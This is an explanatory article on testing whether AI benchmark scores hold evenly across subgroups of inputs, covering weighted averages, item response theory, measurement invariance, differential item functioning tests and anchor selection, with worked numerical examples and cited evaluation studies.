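# Testing whether an AI capability holds evenly across subgroups of inputs

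## What a single score assumes about the inputs behind it

An AI evaluation usually takes the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items. Researchers run a model on each item and mark its answer. Most benchmarks report an aggregate score, the average over all items. Items differ in subject, language, phrasing and type of request, and those that share such a feature form a subgroup of inputs. A model can perform far better on one subgroup than on another without the average showing the difference. The methods for checking this come mostly from psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological tests, where researchers have long had to determine whether an exam measures the same thing in everyone who takes it.

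Suppose a benchmark has 900 history items and 100 chemistry items. Model A answers 85% of each kind correctly. Model B answers 95% of the history items correctly but only 35% of the chemistry items. B gets 855 + 35 = 890 of the 1,000 items right, so its overall score is 89%, higher than A's 85%, even though it is much worse at chemistry.

### Where the weights come from

The aggregate score is a weighted mean of the subgroup scores. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write it in a form that covers any number of subgroups:

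aggregate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the model's accuracy in a subgroup and w is that subgroup's share of the items. In the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. This ratio reflects how many questions of each kind the benchmark's builders happened to collect, not necessarily a judgment that history matters nine times as much as chemistry. With equal weights, B's score drops to 65% and A's stays at 85%. The two tie when history makes up five sixths of the test, so adding 80 chemistry questions of the same sort would eliminate B's lead without any change in either model.

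Real benchmarks weight some subjects more heavily than others. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used language model exam, has 14,042 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, count 10,889 items outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), so non-STEM subjects carry 77.55% of the weight. More elaborate scoring does not fix this by itself. According to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), a single ability estimate from pooled MMLU answers may still mostly reflect the subjects with the most items.

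How much the weights matter depends on the models. B's lead over A is 0.9 × 10 points minus 0.1 × 50 points, and different weights can reverse it only because B is ahead in one subject and behind in the other. If one model leads in every subgroup, no choice of weights can put it second. That probably explains why reweighting sometimes changes a ranking very little. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 models of genetic sequences, reports a correlation of 0.988 between its ranking from pooled results and its ranking that weights each category equally.

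Language models change order more often. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) relabels the items of 54 benchmarks by subject and skill and compares 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It finds that 29.5% of model pairs rank in one order on science items and in the opposite order on items about art and sports. Some of these reversals are presumably due to chance, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places on a new sample of questions. But among English-language pairs whose overall accuracies are within five points of each other, the median gap is 1.24 points overall and 4.70 points when measured subject by subject. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), weighting the component benchmarks equally changed parts of the ranking, and leaving out either of two components reversed the order of two closely matched models. A leaderboard's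 broad order seems to hold under most reasonable weightings, but neighbouring models often swap places, which matters because buyers are usually choosing between neighbours.

### Ability and difficulty

Reweighting raw accuracy can't show whether B is bad at chemistry or the chemistry questions are hard. To separate the two, psychometricians use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical formulas that give the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The data for IRT are a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which works on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix.

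Three versions are in common use. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fit all of them to the answers of about 100 language models, in this notation:

- One parameter (1PL, or the Rasch model): P = σ(θ − b)
- Two parameters (2PL): P = σ(a(θ − b))
- Three parameters (3PL): P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability, which the analyst can't observe directly and estimates from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability. Its discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right, about 0.25 on a question with four options. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 +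 e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

Under the one-parameter formula, a model with ability 1 has a probability of σ(1), or 73%, of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly. If the item has a discrimination of 2, the argument doubles and the probability rises to σ(2), or 88%. A guessing parameter of 0.25 raises it further to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88, or about 91%. A weaker model, with ability 0, would have a 50% chance under the first two formulas and 62.5% under the last.

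A plain average is a fair summary of a model's ability when the one-parameter formula holds. *Models*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, argues that the number of right answers is then a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that once the total is known, which items the model got right doesn't affect the estimate of θ. For example, suppose a model gets exactly one of two items right, where one has difficulty −1 and the other has difficulty 1. The odds that it got the easier one right are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. θ cancels out of these odds, so they are the same for a strong model and a weak one. Under the two-parameter formula, the sufficient statistic is instead a total that weights each item by its discrimination. Anyone who reports a bare average as a measure of ability is therefore implicitly assuming something close to the one-parameter formula.

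In all three formulas, a model with higher ability also has a better chance on every item, however hard the item is. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, make this point about the one- and two-parameter versions and then give cases in which real models depart from it. Two versions of Llama-3-70B, called OpenBuddy and Smaug, score 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a difference of seven answers in 5,761. Yet OpenBuddy is ahead on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug is ahead on logic puzzles with three objects. Subgroups can also be defined by which option is correct. Two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, score almost the same on a task with 250 items, but one is about 30 points better where the correct option is A and the other is about 35 points better where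 it is C. Luo and colleagues chose these pairs from 1,348 models as illustrations, so the pairs show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

### A hard subgroup or a weak model

The history and chemistry example contains a reversal of this kind. It is too large to be luck, and a single ability per model cannot produce it. The scores do not support the conclusion that B is the uneven model, though that seems the obvious answer.

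Under the one-parameter formula, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are θ − b. If all items within a subject are equally hard, B's log-odds are 2.94 in history and −0.62 in chemistry, a fall of about 3.6, while A's are 1.73 in both. If the two sets of questions are equally hard, A is even and B is much weaker in chemistry. If the chemistry questions are harder by 3.6, B is equally able in both subjects and A, which scored 85% in each, is much stronger in chemistry. If they are harder by an amount between 0 and 3.6, both models are uneven. The predicted scores depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to both leaves the scores unchanged. More answers from A and B to the same kinds of question therefore would not show which case holds.

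Testing more models would help show whether the chemistry set is hard or model B is weak at chemistry. If most of twenty further models drop as much as B does from history to chemistry, the chemistry set is hard and model A is the exception, but if most score about the same on both, B has a weakness. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, make the general point, in discussing a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, that when models diverge across sets of items, either the sets measure different things or they measure one thing at different levels of difficulty. An analyst has to estimate the difficulty of each set before looking for differences that difficulty doesn't explain.

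One limitation of this remedy is that it measures difficulty only for the pool of models used in the estimate. If every model in the pool learned little chemistry because they all trained on similar text, their shared ignorance will show up as difficulty in the questions. The comparison can therefore show that B is worse at chemistry than its history score would predict, given how other models do, but not that language models in general are worse at chemistry than at history. It is not obvious what could show that, since there is no common unit for comparing a chemistry question with a history question.

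Raw accuracy is still the right measure for some purposes. A company that wants a chemistry assistant cares more that B fails 65% of questions like these than why it does. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use raw accuracy. Their measure, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model's accuracies in the various subgroups lie close to its overall mean. Across 19 benchmarks and 36 models, they find large differences. When they thin out over-represented material, the average on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, shifts substantially, while the average on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stays fairly stable. These results are good evidence about whether an average describes its subgroups. But HARMONY doesn't correct for difficulty, so a low value could come from uneven ability or from one hard subgroup.

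A tester can keep a question's content fixed and change only its form, instead of using a pool of other models. The same chemistry question in English and in Swahili gives a much closer comparison than a chemistry question and a history question. Psychometricians do something related when they link two exams, which means putting their results on one scale. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, lists linking among the theory's standard uses.

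### Three designs

Studies of uneven performance in language models group their data in three ways. Each grouping answers a different question, but the statistics look similar, so readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Some studies group a test's items by content, such as history against chemistry. Paquin and Jain, for example, divide MMLU into its scientific and technical subjects and the rest. Every model takes every item, so the groups contain items rather than models. This design can test whether one ability accounts for the results in both groups, or whether the items in one group become hard for different reasons than the items in the other. Paquin and Jain call their procedure "the item-side analogue of measurement invariance, not invariance itself". Measurement invariance means that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of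 scores whatever group they belong to, and here there is only one group of test-takers. As Paquin and Jain say, finding that MMLU's two groups of items behave differently does not prove that the test works differently for some models than for others.

Some tests give a model the same items in different languages, phrasings or prompt formats to learn whether form alone changes the result. This works only if the content really is the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that 76.1% of the questions in the Korean counterpart of MMLU are about science and technology, while the English original leans towards the humanities and social sciences. A gap between a model's two scores may therefore reflect the subjects rather than the language. Dhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using translations of one set of items, including 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages.

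Even with perfect translations the old ambiguity comes back in a milder form. Suppose every model does worse in Swahili. Are the Swahili items harder, or are the models less able in Swahili? Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, who study whether models refuse harmful prompts in ten languages, give each possibility its own term:

P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

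The prompt's discrimination is α. The first bracket describes the model, where θ is its general robustness and δ is its own gain or loss in the language in question. The second describes the prompt and the language, where β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. Separating these terms is useful, but the responses alone do not determine all of them. Adding the same amount to every model's δ in Swahili and to γ for Swahili changes no prediction, so a prior assumption or a convention has to determine how much of a loss shared by all models is assigned to δ and how much to γ.

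Dhar and colleagues use anchor items, which an analyst assumes work the same way in every group, to put the groups on one scale. They choose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changes least across languages, then look for other items that have shifted relative to these. They therefore don't have to assume that models are equally able in every language, but they can detect only items whose difficulty shifts relative to the anchors. They would miss a translation effect that made every item harder by the same amount, because the ranks would not change.

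Prompt formats raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, treats 6,005 prompt configurations as 6,005 groups and analyses the answers of five open-weight models. It notes that changing the prompt alters the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model at once, unlike grouping human examinees by sex or race.

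**One design gives the same items to different model families**, which are sets of models that share a developer or a base model. Stewart and colleagues compare 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on a set of harmful requests. They first match the models on their estimated overall tendency to refuse, then look for requests on which matched models from the two companies still differ. Paquin and Jain make a similar comparison on MMLU in an appendix, with Llama models as the reference group. Of the three designs, only this one corresponds directly to the classical human case, in which two groups take the same exam and the psychometrician checks whether people of equal ability have an equal chance of answering each question correctly. A difference that remains after matching is called differential item functioning (DIF), and the formal tests for it were designed for this situation.

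A gap between the families' average scores does not count as DIF, since one company's models may refuse more overall. A weakness that both families share does not count either. If every OpenAI and Anthropic model did much worse on chemistry than on other topics, and by the same amount, a comparison of the two families would not flag it.

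## How psychometrics tests for measurement invariance and item bias

The usual definition of measurement invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Let x be a test-taker's scores, w the ability or abilities behind them, and v the test-taker's group. A test is invariant if

Pr(x | w, v) = Pr(x | w)

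for every combination of values. In other words, someone who already knows a test-taker's ability can't predict the score any better by learning the group. The groups don't have to be equally able. One can score far below the other on an invariant test, provided that its ability is lower by a matching amount. The property also belongs to one particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women and stop being so once an analyst splits each sex by age. Likewise, a benchmark that works the same way for two developers' models could still work differently for large models and small ones.

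### Levels of invariance

Nobody can observe w, so researchers test for invariance through a model of how ability produces scores. One tradition uses factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved abilities. When an exam has several subtests, the model for each subtest is a straight line:

score = intercept + loading × ability + remainder

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero. The loading is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The remainder is whatever is specific to that subtest, including measurement error. Researchers fit these lines in all groups at once, then require more and more of the parts to be equal across groups, so each level in this table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

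| Level | What is equal across groups | What an analyst may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests depend on which ability, and the sign of each loading | Whether the groups have the same set of abilities, but no scores |
| Metric | The size of the loadings | How ability varies within each group and how it relates to other traits |
| Scalar ("strong" in Meredith's terms) | The intercepts | The groups' average abilities |
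| Strict | The spread of the remainders | Individual scores from different groups, for instance against one pass mark |

Suppose the expected score on a vocabulary subtest is 10 + 2 × ability in one group and 8 + 2 × ability in another. The loadings (the 2s) are equal, so metric invariance holds, and one more unit of ability raises the expected score by two points in either group. The intercepts (10 and 8) differ, so scalar invariance fails. If the two groups had the same average ability, their average scores would still differ by two points, and it would be wrong to interpret that gap as a difference in ability.

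Strict invariance matters when a decision depends on a single score. Suppose two test-takers from different groups have equal ability and an expected score of 50, and the pass mark is 60. If the residuals (the parts of scores that ability doesn't explain) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 10 in the second, the first test-taker has about a 2% chance of passing and the second about 16%. Comparing group averages would not reveal this difference. Meredith makes this argument about hiring and admissions, and concludes that practical users of tests need strict invariance, while scalar invariance may be enough for a scientist. He also calls all these conditions idealizations, whose existence in real tests "can never be finally established in practice".

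Meredith's own data, the scores of 86 women and 71 men aged about 53 on 12 cognitive subtests, fall short of scalar invariance. A model with three abilities and the same loadings for both sexes fits acceptably only if it allows gaps between the sexes on some subtests that the three abilities don't explain. When Meredith removed those gaps, the model had eight fewer parameters, but the misfit statistic rose from 143 to 191, and a fit that poor would occur by chance in only about two samples in a thousand. Meredith thinks the gap on the general-knowledge subtest almost certainly arose because these men had more education than the women, which would not be a fault in the questions.

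Most benchmarks have pass-or-fail items rather than subtests with graded scores, so the curves of IRT replace the straight line. *Score-Based Tests of Differential Item Functioning in the Two-Parameter Model* (Wang, Strobl and colleagues, 2016) explains that a loading corresponds to an item's discrimination, and a threshold, which replaces the intercept, corresponds to its difficulty. Equal discriminations across groups therefore amount to metric invariance, and scalar invariance requires equal difficulties as well. A single pass-or-fail item needs no separate check for strict invariance, because its chance of a pass also determines its variance. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) used both approaches to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

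### Differential item functioning and average gaps

DIF is a failure of invariance in one item. In the form that Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, use, an analyst takes a reference group R and a second group F, and compares the log-odds of passing for two test-takers who have the same ability θ but belong to different groups:

log-odds in F − log-odds in R = r + sθ

If r and s are both zero, the item has no DIF. If s is zero and r is not, the DIF is uniform, so the item favours the same group by the same amount at every ability level. If s is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. For example, with r = −0.5 and s = 0.5, the item is harder for F among test-takers of average ability (θ = 0), equally hard for both groups at θ = 1, and easier for F above that.

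A gap between the groups' average pass rates does not by itself indicate DIF. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, a difference between the groups in ability itself, and insist on the need to "compare the comparable". Suppose 50% of low-ability and 90% of high-ability test-takers pass an item, whichever group they are in. If R has 20 low-ability and 60 high-ability members and F has 60 and 20, R's pass rate is 80% and F's is 60%. The item has no DIF, because the 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability.

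### The Mantel-Haenszel test on one item

The most widely known test for DIF works by sorting test-takers into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and comparing the groups within each band. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted it from a general statistical method for sets of two-by-two tables. Here are invented results for one item with two bands:

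| Ability band | Group | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | R | 20 | 20 |
| Low | F | 10 | 30 |
| High | R | 36 | 4 |
| High | F | 30 | 10 |

R's overall pass rate is 70% and F's is 50%, again a gap of 20 points. This time each group has 40 members in each band, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap.

In the low band, the odds of passing are 20 to 20 for R and 10 to 30 for F, so R's odds are three times as high. In the high band, they are 36 to 4 against 30 to 10, or 9 against 3, which is again three times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines the bands into one common odds ratio. If A and B are R's passes and fails in a band, C and D are F's, and T is the number of test-takers in the band, then

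α = Σ(A × D / T) ÷ Σ(B × C / T)

The low band contributes 20 × 30 / 80 = 7.5 to the numerator and 20 × 10 / 80 = 2.5 to the denominator. The high band contributes 36 × 10 / 80 = 4.5 and 4 × 30 / 80 = 1.5. The ratio is 12 / 4 = 3. A value of 1 would mean no DIF.

A significance test goes with this estimate. In the low band, 30 of the 80 test-takers passed. If group made no difference, R would be expected to have 15 of those passes, and 33 passes in the high band. R actually has 20 and 36, a total of 8 more than expected. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square for this excess is about 7.3, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than 1% of the time.

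The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam producer, converts the odds ratio α to its own scale using the formula −2.35 × ln(α). The item's value is −2.35 × 1.10, or about −2.58, and the minus sign means that the item is harder for F. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page about a program for Rasch analysis, describes the three classes ETS uses, which depend on the size of the value, ignoring the sign. Class A is negligible. Class B starts at 1 unit, provided the value differs significantly from zero. Class C, "moderate to large", starts at 1.5 units, and the size must also be significantly greater than 1.

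At 2.58 units, the item's effect is large. But with only 160 test-takers, the standard error is about 0.9 units, and by Winsteps' approximate rule the value would have to exceed about 2.8 to be significantly greater than 1, so the item is in class B. Because an item's class depends on the number of test-takers as well as on how the item behaves, twice as many test-takers with the same pass rates would move it to class C.

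DIF can also be present when both groups have the same overall pass rate. Suppose R is unchanged and F's pass rates are still 25% in the low band and 75% in the high band, but F has 8 low-ability and 72 high-ability members. F then passes 2 + 54 = 56 times out of 80, as often as R, but R's odds of passing are still three times F's in each band.

### Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

The Mantel-Haenszel formula can miss non-uniform DIF because it averages over bands. If the two groups' results in the high band are swapped, F has 36 passes and 4 fails there, and R has 30 and 10. R's odds of passing the item are then three times F's among weaker test-takers, but F's are three times R's among stronger ones. The common odds ratio falls to 9 / 7, or about 1.29, which is −0.59 on the ETS scale and negligible by its rules.

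Logistic regression handles this case. For each item, the analyst fits

logit P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

where logit P is the log-odds of a pass, S is the matching score and G is 0 for group R and 1 for group F. A non-zero β₂ with β₃ at zero indicates uniform DIF, and a non-zero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. With S equal to 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band, the original item gives β₂ = −1.10 and β₃ = 0. The altered item gives β₂ = −1.10 and β₃ = 2.20, so the reversal shows up as a large interaction.

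Lord's chi-square uses IRT and does without bands. The analyst estimates the item's discrimination and difficulty separately in each group, takes the two differences, and weighs them against their combined uncertainty:

χ² = dᵀ(V_R + V_F)⁻¹d

Here d is the vector of the two differences, and V_R and V_F are the sampling covariance matrices of the two groups' estimates. If the true curves are the same, the statistic exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. If an analyst compares difficulty alone, and the two estimates differ by 0.5 with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0225 + 0.04) = 0.25. The difference is then two standard errors, so the chi-square is 4, just above the 5% cut-off of 3.84 for a single parameter.

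The choice of test affects which items an analyst flags. Kaptur and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments*, simulated 29 items based on an international mathematics exam for schools. When they raised an item's difficulty by 0.4 for one group, the effect on the ETS scale ranged from 0.4 to 2.6 depending on the item, so items fell into all three ETS classes. When they raised its discrimination by 0.4 instead, the effect never exceeded 0.06 and every item stayed in class A. A change of that size in discrimination also tends to alter pass rates less, so the statistic's insensitivity is only part of the reason for the low values. But an evaluator who relies on the ETS classes alone will find mostly items that are harder for one group at every ability level.

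### The circularity of anchors

Lord's test compares item difficulties between groups, but difficulties have no natural zero, so each group's estimates are on a separate scale. To align the scales, the analyst needs anchor items that work the same way in both groups. Testing for differential item functioning (DIF) therefore requires already knowing which items are free of it. Matching on total score has the same problem, because the total is computed from the items being tested.

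Wallin and Huang illustrate the effect of a bad anchor with five items under the one-parameter formula. On the correct scale, the items' log-odds shifts in group F are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so three items are unbiased and two favour F. If an analyst wrongly anchors on the fifth item, setting its shift to zero, the shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and F's average ability is overestimated by 0.8. The three unbiased items now appear biased against F, and the most biased item appears unbiased. Both versions predict exactly the same responses, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the mistake.

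The standard remedy is iterative purification. The analyst starts with all items as anchors, tests each one, drops those that show DIF from the anchor set, and retests every item against the remaining anchors until the set stops changing. A simple version measures how far each item's shift is from the average shift of the current anchors and drops the furthest item each time. In the example, the average is 0.28 and the fifth item is furthest from it, so that item is dropped first. The average of the remaining four is 0.15, and the fourth item is dropped next. The three items left are the ones without DIF, and their shifts agree with each other.

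Now suppose the true shifts are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.48, and the two unbiased items are furthest from it. The procedure drops them one after the other and stops with the three biased items as its anchors. Purification keeps the items that agree with most of the others, so it keeps the wrong ones if DIF affects most items in the same direction. Wallin and Huang warn that convergence is no evidence that the anchors are invariant.

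In their study of refusals in ten languages, Zhang and colleagues first set aside prompts that nearly all or almost no models handled safely. Purification then left no anchors, because a prompt can be stable in one language and shift in another. So they computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, averaged it for each prompt, and used the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as approximate anchors. They tested this method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had shifted. When half of the prompts had shifted, equally often in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had shifted. When half had shifted and all of those had become harder, 60% of the anchors had shifted, which is worse than the 50% expected from random choice. When a quarter of the prompts had shifted, all in one direction, 8% of the anchors had shifted.

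Zhang and colleagues regard the one-sided case as a worst case. With the mix of directions they estimate for their real data (59% harder, 41% easier), 27% of the anchors were bad when half of the prompts had shifted. This is weak reassurance because, as they acknowledge, the estimated mix depends on the anchors they chose. As a more independent check, they also tested the prompts by logistic regression on total scores. The anchors showed some DIF, but clearly less than the other candidates.

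### Methods without chosen anchors

Newer methods don't need a hand-picked anchor set. Some penalize every non-zero shift while fitting the model, so that most estimated shifts become exactly zero and only those with strong support in the data remain. The items with zero shifts then serve as anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that this approach implicitly assumes that many items are free of DIF. According to Wallin and Huang, the method developed in that paper picks the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. Under the one-parameter formula, this puts the zero at the median shift. If the shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0, so the method recovers the correct scale without a named anchor. If they are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the median is 0.8, and the method fails, as purification does.

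The advance is mostly in how uncertainty is handled. If an analyst selects anchors from the data but computes confidence intervals as though the anchors had been fixed in advance, the intervals will usually be wrong, commonly too narrow. The analyst can avoid this by stating the assumption about the scale explicitly and deriving the intervals from it.

Another approach compares items in pairs instead of estimating each item's shift separately. In the five-item example, the fifth item's shift exceeds the first's by 0.8 on both the correct scale (0.8 − 0) and the wrong one (0 − (−0.8)). Because this difference doesn't depend on where the zero is, researchers can estimate it from the responses without an anchor. But the difference doesn't show which of the two items shifted, and it is zero when both shifted by the same amount.

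All of these methods require an assumption about the shifts across items, for instance that most are zero or that they average to zero. Wallin and Huang note that the responses alone cannot justify either assumption. For a language benchmark, it may be easier to defend choosing an anchor item for its content, such as an arithmetic problem written in digits, than to defend a claim about most items. But a model could still process digits differently when the surrounding text is in Swahili.

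### A gap that all models share

The same indeterminacy affects any comparison between subgroups of inputs or versions of a test. In general form, the decomposition that Zhang and colleagues use is

logit P = a_i[(θ_j + δ_jg) − (b_i + γ_g + τ_ig)]

for model j answering item i in subgroup or version g. The item's discrimination is now a and its baseline difficulty b. As before, θ and δ belong to the model, γ to g as a whole, and τ to this one item in g. The item's DIF is τ.

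Raising γ and every model's δ in g by the same number c changes no prediction, because both brackets rise by c. Adding c to γ and subtracting it from τ for every item in g also changes no prediction, because the second bracket stays the same. An analyst therefore can't tell these versions apart, however many responses they collect.

Take three models and three items, each with a discrimination of 1, in English and in Swahili. Models A and B each lose 1 unit of log-odds in Swahili on items 1 and 2 and lose 2 units on item 3. Model C loses 2, 2 and 3. Each column below is a complete explanation of these results:

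| Term | Swahili is harder | The models are weaker in Swahili | Every item became harder in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ for Swahili | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| δ for models A, B, C | 0, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −2 | 0, 0, −1 |
| τ for items 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

For example, model C's loss on item 3 is 1 + 1 + 1 in the first column, 2 + 1 in the second and 1 + 2 in the third. In all three explanations, C loses 1 unit more than A and B, and every model loses 1 unit more on item 3 than on the other two items. Responses can establish such differences between models or between items. The remaining unit, which every model loses on every item, could come from the language, the models or the translation.

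Statistical conventions will assign that unit somewhere, and readers can easily mistake the assignment for a finding. Zhang and colleagues take English as the reference and use a prior that pulls most values of τ towards zero. When they refitted their statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, the ranking of AI models by general robustness changed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.88. The lists of the 100 largest prompt shifts changed much more, with two lists sharing about 55 entries on average, compared with about four expected by chance. The most extreme values of τ therefore depend partly on the choice of reference language.

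DIF tests are designed to remove any gap that all items share equally. Suppose every item is harder by 1 unit in Swahili, under the one-parameter formula. A model with ability 1 then performs in Swahili as a model with ability 0 performs in English, and its total score falls to the same level. A Mantel-Haenszel test that treats the two versions as groups will match the model's Swahili answers with the English answers of weaker models, so it will flag no items even if every model is much worse in Swahili. This suits an exam for people, where the examiner wants to know whether questions are fair to groups that may differ in ability, but it doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to know whether models are less capable or less safe on some kinds of input. That evaluator has to look at the raw gap first and then find evidence from outside the responses about its cause. For example, bilingual experts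 could check the translations, or people equally fluent in both languages could take both versions.

### How a second ability produces DIF

Both IRT and matching on a total score usually treat a test as a measure of one ability. Often an item also draws on another. Suppose the log-odds of solving a mathematics item are

a₁ × mathematics + a₂ × reading + d

with the same a₁, a₂ and d for everyone, so that the item treats all test-takers alike once both abilities are known. Let groups R and F be equally good at mathematics, but let everyone in R have a reading ability of 0 and everyone in F a reading ability of −1. An analyst matches them on mathematics alone. On a word problem with a₂ = 1, F's log-odds are lower by 1 at every level of mathematics, which is 2.35 units on the ETS scale and large enough in size for class C. On an equation with a₂ = 0, the groups do equally well. The word problem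 shows DIF even though its parameters are the same in both groups.

Reading ability varies within real groups, so the analyst has to average over the reading abilities found in each group at a given level of mathematics. As Wallin and Huang explain, DIF can appear whenever these distributions differ between the groups, because test-takers matched on one ability can still differ in others that the item requires. Two language model families that tie on a science benchmark could produce the same pattern. If one family is better at arithmetic and the other at recalling facts, calculation items will tend to show DIF in one direction and factual items in the other.

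For DIF to appear, the second ability must also matter more for some items than for others. If every item were a word problem with a₂ = 1, all of F's log-odds would fall by the same amount, and DIF tests couldn't distinguish the loss from the overall gap. If the two groups had the same distribution of reading ability at each level of mathematics, no item would show DIF, however much reading it required. A benchmark can therefore pass every DIF test between two model families and still measure two abilities.

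Meredith argues that group differences in "relatively unimportant factors" will produce evidence of item bias, and that most bias probably comes from such factors. Whether a factor is unimportant depends on the purpose of the test, and the statistics are the same whether it is or not. Reading is a nuisance in an exam that is supposed to measure mathematics, but arithmetic is arguably part of chemistry, so a chemistry item that requires it may be a good item that exposes a real weakness.

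### What a flag on an item means

A flagged item may have an error in its wording or translation, or it may draw on a second ability. Sound items can also be flagged by chance. At the 5% level, a test of all 14,042 MMLU items would flag about 700 even if none had any DIF. Wallin and Huang report that fitting the usual symmetric IRT curve to an item whose true curve is asymmetric can make DIF appear where there is none, and that a more flexible curve removed some of the apparent DIF in an international school exam. Matching on total score can also make sound items appear to shift. If items differ in discrimination and the groups differ in average ability, two test-takers from different groups with the same total may differ in expected ability.

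Someone who understands the content therefore has to examine each flagged item and propose a reason for the difference. An analyst can remove the item, but the test may then lose its only coverage of some topic. The analyst can also keep the item and give it separate parameters in each group, although it then contributes less to the comparison between groups. Sometimes flagged items have little net effect on the total score. If one item lowers F's chance of passing by 10 percentage points at a given ability and another raises it by 10, F's expected total at that ability is unchanged. Ten items that each lower it by 3 points would reduce F's expected total by 0.3 marks, though a statistical test of any one of them might not detect a difference.

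## The case for one overall score

Uneven items matter less if models that do well on one kind of task also do well on most others, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI, a research organization, ranked language models on a set of benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the models were in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means the orders were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI therefore combines the results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It compares the index to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks.

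An overall score is also needed to track progress over time, because a single benchmark can compare only models of roughly the right strength for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. An overall score can remain useful for longer than any one benchmark, and it gives developers a single trend to examine, which sixty separate scores would not. Anthropic (2026) included its own version of the ECI in the system card, a kind of safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, the trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break. The change was relevant to whether AI had begun to automate AI research,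 though Anthropic attributed it to human researchers.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The method of Ho and colleagues applies the two-parameter IRT formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 0. A middling model scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. The middling model also scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A new model has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The old and new models have no benchmark in common, but the middling model's scores on both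 benchmarks place them on the same scale, four units apart.

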